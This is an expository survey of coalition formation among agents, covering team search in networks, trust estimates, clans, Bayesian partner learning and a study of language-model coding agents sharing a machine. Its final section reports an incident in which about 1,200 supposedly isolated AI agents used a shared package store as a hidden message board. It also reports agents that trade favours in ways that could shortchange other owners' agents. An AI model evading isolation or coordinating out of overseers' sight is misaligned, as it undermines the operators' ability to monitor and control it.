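Rewiring can make smaller teams possible. Suppose a medic, two drivers and a translator form the line medic–driver 1–driver 2–translator, and a task needs one person from each profession. The only connected team with all three professions includes both drivers. If the medic replaces the link to driver 1 with a link to driver 2, the medic, driver 2 and the translator can do the task. The medic now shares the reward with two partners instead of three, and driver 1 is free for other work.

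But a change that helps one agent can harm the others. If driver 1 replaces its link to the medic with one to the translator, the medic has no links left and nobody can do the task. Driver 1 may still gain if it often gets work that needs only a driver and a translator. A rule based only on the agent's own prospects would then lead it to make the change.

### Finding a team of experts

In 2009, Lappas, Liu and Terzi studied how to choose one team from a social network. The team must have every skill that a task requires, and its members should be able to communicate easily. Their problem does not require dividing all the agents into coalitions, because everyone outside the team stays free.

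Communication cost can mean a team's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two members, or its spanning-tree cost, which is the lowest total length of links that connects the whole team. Suppose two teams are available for a task that needs a medic, a driver, a translator and an engineer, and every link has length 1.

| Team | Diameter | Spanning-tree cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialists in a line | 3 | 3 |
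| Four other specialists, each with a link only to a coordinator | 2 | 4 |

The coordinator's team has the smaller diameter, so it suits a task where messages must arrive quickly. If each link takes a lot of resources to maintain, the line is better because its spanning-tree cost is lower. Diameter doesn't account for team size, so the coordinator could add 100 more people without raising it above 2.

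A simple method finds a team whose diameter is at most twice the minimum. It starts with each medic in turn, adds the nearest person with each missing skill, and includes everyone on the shortest paths to them. It then keeps the team with the smallest diameter. Let D be the diameter of the best team. Every other skill can be found within distance D of that team's medic. When the method starts from that medic, it adds nobody farther away than D, so no two members are more than 2D apart.

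Minimizing the spanning-tree cost is NP-hard because it includes the set cover problem as a special case. If everyone has a link of length 1 to everyone else, a team of k people has a cost of k − 1, so minimizing the cost means finding the smallest team with all the required skills.

In *Multiagent-Based Allocation of Complex Tasks in Social Networks*, Wang and Jiang also look for people who are close to one another in the network. Their method assigns a mobile software agent to each part of a task, so it needs no central planner.

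### Widening the search hop by hop

A company that needs help from other organizations' AI agents may not have a map of the whole network. In *Internet of Agentic AI*, Yang and Zhu (2026) propose a four-step procedure in which the company searches nearby first. Each point in their network is an organization or computer that hosts one or more agents, such as a clinic with software for reading forms.

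1. The organization with the task lists the abilities it needs and finds everyone within one hop, meaning its direct neighbours.
2. It considers groups that include itself and together have all the required abilities.
3. For each group, it assigns the parts of the task and checks that the reward would cover every member's costs.
4. If any groups pass, it chooses the one that needs the least total effort. Otherwise it extends the search by one hop and tries again, up to a set limit.

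Yang and Zhu tested the procedure on a simulated random network of 40 agents. A medical case needed five abilities: reading forms, interpreting scans, making a diagnosis, checking insurance and advising the patient. Each agent had a random selection of these. In the run they describe, the search succeeded at two hops with a group of three, including the agent that started it. The group's total cost was 4.51 and the reward was 8.25. In repeated simulations, as one would expect, agents with more abilities needed smaller groups and shorter searches.

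The test shows that the search can find a suitable group in a small network if the descriptions are correct. It didn't involve real agents reading scans or advising patients. The procedure doesn't check the abilities that agents advertise, and Yang and Zhu leave trust and reputation for future work. A false claim could make the whole process much less reliable because their model multiplies the reliability of the five stages. If one stage is 30% reliable instead of the advertised 90%, the reliability of the whole process falls by two thirds.

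The procedure also assumes there is only one task at a time. An agent that stays out of the group therefore earns nothing, and any payment that covers its costs is enough to make it join. If there were several tasks, a good agent could ask for more.

Stopping at the first distance where a suitable group is found saves time but may miss a cheaper group one hop farther away. Checking every group is also slow when many organizations are in range. Unlike Myerson's rule, the procedure lets members communicate through outsiders, so it can find groups that aren't connected coalitions. Those outsiders would still have to pass on the messages, or the members would have to set up direct links.

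### Good teams without a link

A network can exclude the best team even when the search finds the best outcome the network allows. Suppose the four agents from the first section are connected in a line, in the order 3–1–2–4. Agents 3 and 4 can no longer form a pair, and the highest possible welfare falls from 150 to 145. The loss is small here, but it has no upper limit, because the network would rule out this pair even if it could earn 8,000.

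How much this matters depends on what a missing link means. Two robots out of radio range can't coordinate, but two commuters who don't follow each other on Twitter might be happy to share a car. A planner who treats the commuters' missing link as a prohibition needlessly gives up the saving from a shared ride. When agents without a link could still work together, it makes sense to recalculate the best division with a few extra links. On the line 3–1–2–4, a link between agents 3 and 4 would raise welfare by 5.

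An agent that connects two others may not want to introduce them to each other. Suppose a and c could earn 60 together but are linked only through b, who contributes nothing else. Myerson's payment rule applies the Shapley value to what agents can earn through their links. All three agents are needed to earn the 60, so each gets 20. If a and c had a direct link, they would get 30 each and b would get nothing.

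Myerson calls the rule fair because a new link changes the payoffs of the two agents it joins by the same amount, in this case 10 each. He proves that no other rule for dividing the earnings of each connected group has this property. Under this rule, b loses 20 when a and c are linked, so b has a good reason to keep them apart.

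## Choosing partners by trust and experience

Links show whom an agent can work with, but not who will do the work well. Yang and Zhu's search, for instance, takes the agents' advertised abilities as given. A partner may be less able than it says, or it may be able but abandon the job for a better offer. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) lists uncertainty about other agents' competence among the practical issues that classical game theory did not address. Agents that meet repeatedly can at least remember how earlier jobs went.

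### Turning a record into an estimate

A trust estimate is an agent's estimate, from experience or reports, of how likely a partner is to do its part. The simplest way to get one is to count. If a partner has succeeded in n of N trials, the estimate is

(n + 1)/(N + 2).

Vassileva, Breban and Horsch give a formula for agents that trade with one another in *Agent Reasoning Mechanism for Long-term Coalitions Based on Decision Making and Trust*. It estimates a partner's success rate as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), which is the expected rate if every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the first trial. Eight successes in ten trials give 9/12 = 0.75, one success in one trial gives 2/3 ≈ 0.67, and a partner with no record gets 0.5. The raw success rates in the first two cases would be 0.8 and 1, but a single success is poor evidence that a partner never fails.

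When a task needs every partner to succeed, each partner's estimated chance of success must be higher than for a task done by one agent. If three partners each succeed independently with probability 0.9, all three succeed about 73% of the time. With a probability of 0.75 each, this falls to about 42%.

An agent can update the estimate without storing the whole record. If N includes the latest trial, and e is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

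new estimate = old estimate × (N + 1)/(N + 2) + e/(N + 2).

If a partner has succeeded in eight of ten trials, another failure lowers its estimated chance of success from 0.75 to 0.69. Each new trial counts less as the record grows, which is right only if partners never change. If a partner succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, then breaks down and fails ten times in a row, its estimate is still 0.81.

The usual remedy is to let old experience fade. The agent keeps a fixed fraction d of its old trust t and gives the rest of the weight to the latest experience:

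new trust = d × t + (1 − d) × e.

This rule notices a breakdown quickly, but it also overreacts to bad luck.

### Trading coalitions that last

Breban and Vassileva, in *A Coalition Formation Mechanism Based on Inter-Agent Trust Relationships*, use the fading rule in a simulated online market. Customers and vendors in this market form lasting coalitions, whereas in earlier work on such markets, coalitions lasted for a single transaction and agents remembered nothing. Each vendor gives a discount to the customers in its coalition to try to gain regular customers.

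After each negotiation, both agents update their trust in each other, which starts at 0. In the simulations that Vassileva and colleagues describe, d is 0.5, a success counts as 0.2 and a failure as −0.2. One, two and three successes in a row therefore bring trust to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. The agent then joins the coalition it trusts most, which can mean three things. Suppose a customer has dealt with vendors in three coalitions:

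- Coalition A has one vendor, with trust 0.175.
- Coalition B has two vendors, with trust 0.15 each.
- Coalition C has three vendors with trust 0.1 and one with trust −0.1.

The table shows which coalition the customer joins under each rule and how many coalitions were left after a million interactions in simulations with 100 vendors and various numbers of customers.

| The agent joins the coalition with | Choice in the example | Left with 100 customers | Left with 1,000 | Left with 10,000 |
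|---|---|---|---|---|
| the single most trusted agent | A | 2 | 11 | 35 |
| the highest total trust | B (0.3) | 5 | 7 | 93 |
| the most agents with positive trust | C (3 agents) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Customers generally saved the most, and changed coalitions least often, when they chose a coalition by counting the agents they trusted in it, so Vassileva and colleagues recommend this rule. But the rule produced these savings by putting everyone in one coalition, where every customer gets the 5% discount from every vendor and trust no longer affects the choice of partners. The vendors pay for those discounts, and the reported results include only the customers' gains.

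With the chosen numbers, trust is just under 0.2 after a long run of successes, and a single failure brings it just below 0. The sign of an agent's trust therefore depends only on the latest deal, so the recommended rule counts the agents with whom the last deal went well. Because anyone may join any coalition, trust helps an agent choose a coalition but does not keep an unreliable trader out.

### Clans

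Two agents may be useful to each other without ever wanting help at the same time. *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust* (Griffiths and Luck, 2003) studies agents whose priorities change, so that an agent may refuse a request it would have accepted earlier. To address this, the paper proposes clans, which are groups of agents that trust one another, have similar aims, and favour one another's requests for a while.

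Trust in this model ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the agent's temperament. Optimists start with high trust and raise it more after a success, while pessimists start with low trust and lower it more after a failure. Each agent also records its confidence in each estimate, which grows with experience.

An agent tries to form a clan if at least one of the following is true:

- It often fails to find partners for its plans, and it has itself rejected similar requests that would be valuable to it now.
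- So many of its plans need partners that searching through every agent it knows takes too long.
- It knows or trusts few agents well, apart from some that it trusts with confidence.
- Too many of its joint plans fail once they are under way.

The agent then invites those it trusts most, whatever their abilities, because it cannot predict which abilities it will need. The invitation lists the inviting agent's most frequent goals so the others can judge whether joining is worthwhile. Members tell one another who can do what. They also acquire a "kinship" motivation, which makes helping a fellow member valuable in itself. A member leaves when it stops benefiting or comes to distrust the others.

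In simulations, fewer joint actions failed when agents had clans, and the stronger the kinship motivation, the fewer failed. But agents with weak kinship motivation also had fewer successes than agents without clans, because managing a clan took time they could have spent acting. They had fewer failures only because they attempted less. Successes rose well above the level without clans only when kinship motivation was strong.

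The benefit therefore depended on how much members favoured one another. Griffiths and Luck did not compare these clans with equally loyal groups chosen without regard to trust, so the simulations don't show how much trust itself contributed.

### Adding trust to the kernel

Neither clans nor trading coalitions settle how members should divide a reward. Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues (2005), in *Trusted Kernel-Based Coalition Formation*, combine trust with the kernel, the payoff rule that balances members' outside options. Each agent records how often every other agent has succeeded and combines this with the others' reports, for example as a weighted average. The expected value of having a partner do a task is then

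trust × value of the task − the partner's cost.

Suppose a delivery is worth 100. A partner with a trust estimate of 0.9 and a cost of 40 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50. A cheaper partner with an estimate of 0.6 and a cost of 20 has an expected value of 40. The agents add up these values for every coalition, choose the coalition structure with the highest expected welfare, and divide the proceeds according to the kernel. Reliable agents become more valuable to everyone and can claim a larger share.

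The agents have to tell one another their values, costs and success records, and whoever reports last could adapt its figures to everyone else's. Blankenburg and colleagues prevent this by having all agents encrypt their reports and release the keys only after everyone has confirmed receiving every report. The coalition members also pay one another in a fixed order before the work begins, and each checks the payment made before its own. An agent that pays the wrong amount owes a penalty to the next agent.

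After that, an agent's main reason to do the work properly is the effect on future trust. This is enough if the agent expects many more rounds, but not if it is about to leave.

Blankenburg and colleagues prove that an agent cannot work out which lie would benefit it as long as it knows nothing in advance about the others' values, though such lies may still exist. This condition is hard to maintain because all the reports are public by the end of each round. If later tasks resemble earlier ones, an agent will soon know enough to make a good guess about which lie would help.

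The simulation had six agents, which formed coalitions of up to three and played 200 games with changing tasks. The agents found the best coalition structure after about 167 games, and their payoffs took somewhat longer to settle. This is slow for a group with only six success rates to learn, although the changing tasks made learning harder. The simulation tested how well agents learn fixed success rates, but not how well the method works when agents lie.

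### Learning what a partner is good at

A single trust estimate does not account for differences between tasks. Failing at a hard task should count less against a partner than failing at an easy one, and a partner who is wrong for one task may be fine for another. In *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010), agents therefore learn about each partner's type, or underlying ability.

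In their example, a good carpenter needs an electrician, who may be good, medium or bad. The two can take on an ambitious project, which pays 1,000 if it succeeds, or a moderate one, which pays 500. A failed project pays nothing.

| Electrician | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds | Belief about electrician 2 | Belief about electrician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
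| Medium | 40% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 10% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

An ambitious project with electrician 3 has an expected reward of (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) × 1,000 = 540, compared with 415 for a moderate one. The carpenter tries the ambitious project, and it fails.

The carpenter updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying each belief by the probability of failure with that type. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for good, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for medium and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for bad. Dividing by their total, 0.46, gives new beliefs of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. An ambitious project with electrician 3 is now worth about 370, and a moderate one about 391. An ambitious project with electrician 2 is worth 430, so electrician 2 is the better choice for the next project.

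The carpenter should also consider what it would learn about a partner from each project. Suppose a familiar partner always brings in 500, while an unknown one has a 30% chance of being worth 900 per project and a 70% chance of being worth 300. The unknown partner's average is 480, so an agent that considered only the next project would never try the newcomer. But if the carpenter has ten projects ahead and the first shows how much the newcomer is worth, trying the newcomer brings in 6,060 on average, compared with 5,000 for staying with the familiar partner. The average is higher because the carpenter can return to the familiar partner after losing 200 on one project with a bad newcomer, but can keep a good one and gain an extra 400 on all ten.

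Calculating the best plan exactly is impractical because the agent would have to consider everything it might learn and every coalition that might follow. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's most successful shortcut adds a bonus for information to the expected reward. The newcomer has a 30% chance of being worth 400 more than the familiar partner, so its bonus is 0.3 × 400 = 120. This raises its score from 480 to 600, and it gets the job. The bonus is only a rough guide because it assumes that one project fully reveals a partner's type and counts the benefit for just one later project, however many remain.

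Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compared this method with simpler learners in a simulated software market. Designers, programmers and systems engineers of unknown quality formed companies and bid for projects over 500 rounds. The agents began either with no idea of one another's quality or with misleading beliefs. The table shows average earnings in the last 50 rounds, as a percentage of what agents earned when they knew all the types. In these runs, the agents negotiated at length before each project.

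| How agents judge a coalition | 10 agents, no idea | 10 agents, misled | 5 agents, no idea | 5 agents, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward plus information bonus | 77% | 74% | 50% | 46% |
| Reward if each partner has its most likely type | 70% | 55% | 92% | 41% |
| Expected reward from the next project only | 62% | 58% | 28% | 35% |
| Expected reward, looking one round further ahead | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |

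The information bonus gave the best results in three of the four settings, and misleading beliefs lowered its results by no more than 4 percentage points. Treating each partner as its most likely type worked very well for five agents that began knowing nothing about each other's types, probably because there were only three or four quality levels and the rewards made good partners easy to recognize. Agents that considered only the next project had trouble building up large companies, because a company of two earned its members no more than working alone. They had no reason to form one, even though it could have grown into a better company.

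The successful agents didn't learn much about most of the others. In one experiment, ten agents each held a belief about each of the other nine, and by the end only eight of these 90 beliefs gave the partner's true type a probability above one half. An agent has to find some good partners, which it can do without an accurate opinion of everyone else.

Learning about types also helps when the task changes. In another simulation, five bandits spent 400 rounds on small robberies, for which pairs were best, and then 100 rounds on a train robbery that needed three particular types. With the information bonus, the bandits used what they had learned from the small crimes to assemble the right gang. The other methods did worse both before and after the change.

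These results all come from agents that used the same method and did not try to mislead one another. There is some evidence from a more competitive setting. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier report that Teacy and colleagues adapted the information bonus to choosing sources of information, and that the adapted version far outperformed all the finalists of the 2006 and 2007 International Agent Reputation and Trust Competition.

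### When there is no time to learn

Some agents have to choose partners immediately, without a shared history. *Coalition formation with uncertain heterogeneous information* (2003), by Sarit Kraus, Onn Shehory and Gilad Taase, studies this problem. A business requests proposals for a complex task, and several agents have to join to answer it, each doing a different part. As Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe the setting, the agents know the payment for the whole task and which agents can do which parts, but they don't know what a part would cost another agent, and they have limited time to agree.

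Kraus, Shehory and Taase gave the agents a negotiation protocol and simple rules for choosing partners. In their experiments, the agents' total payoff came very close to the optimum. The optimum was also measured experimentally, so the result is not guaranteed to hold in other settings.

Simple rules might be enough when time is short, because the loss from delay can exceed the savings from finding a better team. Suppose a task pays 100 now and 10 less for each round of delay. A team that costs 60 would earn 40 if it formed at once. If one more round of searching turned up a team that costs 52, that team would earn only 90 − 52 = 38.

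In later work, Kraus and colleagues had agents reach agreement by accepting less than they thought they deserved. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier adapted this approach to their own setting of repeated projects and unknown types. Agents using it without learning earned almost nothing, while those using the information bonus earned nearly half of what fully informed agents could. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier add that a direct comparison would be unfair, since Kraus and colleagues designed their method for unknown costs, not unknown abilities. Together, the results suggest that quick rules work when agents know who can do the job but can't replace experience when they don't.

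### How trust goes wrong

Griffiths and Luck accept that a newcomer cannot join a clan because it has no record, even though it may need a clan more than any other agent. The counting rule also shuts newcomers out if agents always pick the partner with the highest estimate. A newcomer at 0.5 never gets a trial while someone at 0.75 is free, even if the newcomer would succeed 95% of the time. Early bad luck can also exclude a good agent. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 has a one in ten chance of failing its first job, which would lower its estimate to 0.33. If nobody hires it again, the estimate stays wrong. An information bonus helps because it gives agents a reason to test partners they know little about.

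Reports from other agents could also help newcomers, but those agents may lie. Suppose an agent gives half the weight to its own estimate of a partner, 0.9, and a quarter to each of two reports. If both reports come from the partner's rivals and give 0.3, the combined trust falls to 0.6. In the delivery example, this lowers the partner's expected value from 50 to 20, and the cheaper partner gets the job. Encryption keeps the rivals from seeing other reports before they send their own, but they already know that a low figure hurts a competitor.

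Even honest reports of trust can mislead, because an optimistic agent may give 0.8 to a partner that a pessimistic agent would give 0.6. For this reason, members of Griffiths and Luck's clans share only the names of capable agents, not how much they trust them. Griffiths (2005) later extended clans so that members also share trust information.

An agent that relies only on its own experience avoids false reports, but a partner can still exploit it by building trust on small jobs. For example, the partner might complete nine deliveries worth 10 each and then disappear with a cargo worth 1,000. After the theft, the agent still estimates the partner's reliability at 10/12 = 0.83, because the rule counts jobs without weighting them by value.

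False identities can distort the division of rewards, as an earlier section explained. They also undermine trust estimates, because an agent with a poor record can start again under a new name. An agent with one success in eight trials has an estimate of 0.2, but if registration is free, it can register again and return to the initial estimate of 0.5.

One defence is to give every new agent a lower starting score. With the rule (n + 1)/(N + 5), a new name starts at 0.2, and the agent gains nothing by changing its name. But honest newcomers then take longer to build trust. They need eleven successes in a row to reach 0.75, compared with two under the original rule. A registration fee or some proof of identity would deter cheats without making newcomers wait so long, but someone would have to run the register.

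Loyalty also has drawbacks. A clan member may help a fellow member with a job worth 8 to it and turn down an outsider's job worth 10. The member can still benefit if the favour is returned. But members then gather experience mostly about one another and may overlook a better team outside the clan. Agents without such loyalty can also miss better partners. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier note that once agents have negotiated a structure that seems stable given their beliefs, they have little interest in exploring alternatives, so mistaken beliefs about outsiders can persist.

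Nardin and Sichman's *A Study of the Influence of Trust in Coalition Formation* found that trust significantly influenced how coalitions developed, but only in some cases. The simulated agents played the prisoner's dilemma with one another, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats.

### Promises among language-model agents

The programmer chooses how often the agents in these simulations keep their agreements. Agents built on language models make promises in ordinary language, and nobody sets how often they keep them. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied such promises among coding agents that had to share a computer.

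Each of five agents had to rebuild a program from its executable and documentation. They could run and test code only on a shared machine, which one agent could use at a time. Each agent had a private deadline, usually 25 minutes, and 1,000 credits for bidding. In every round, the agents announced their bids, could exchange private messages, and then voted on the order and length of their turns. They did up to four tasks in sequence and could carry notes from one to the next.

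The instructions made bids the main basis for deciding who went first, but some agents still made deals, giving up a place in return for a later favour or agreeing to take turns for the rest of a task. One agent kept an earlier deal to its own disadvantage, explaining that a commitment has to hold even then.

Other language models classified the rounds of negotiation. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each behaviour appeared during one task. "Loyalty" means giving up a better option to honour a standing arrangement, and "exclusion" means favouring a partner over others with similar claims.

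| Model | Trading favours | Forming a coalition | Loyalty | Protecting a reputation | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 30 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 6 | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | none | none | none | none |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | none | none | none | none |

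These figures measure how often the behaviours appeared, so they don't show how often agents kept their promises. Loyalty in 11% of rounds could mean that Opus 5 kept nearly every promise but seldom had one to keep, or that it broke many. To find out which, an experimenter would have to record each promise, when it came due, and what the agent did. Counting separately the promises an agent could gain by breaking would also help, because it has no reason to break the others.

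Trading favours, coalitions, loyalty and concern for reputation all disappeared when GLM-5.3's memory lasted for only one round of negotiation. Even with longer memory, some agents that had cooperated early on later dropped their arrangements and started bidding against each other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their own design may be partly responsible, since the report each agent wrote after a task encouraged it to discard any strategy that had not completed the task.

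Similar behaviour has appeared outside experiments. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages as a message board. The agents invented signals for reserving and blocking shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

Kumar and colleagues did not relate such arrangements to missed deadlines or completed work, so it is unknown whether the arrangements help the agents as a group. They have not yet tested groups that mix different models, but they warn that if stronger models trade favours among themselves and cheaper ones do not take part, the owner of a cheaper agent could get less time on the machine even when that agent bids just as high.
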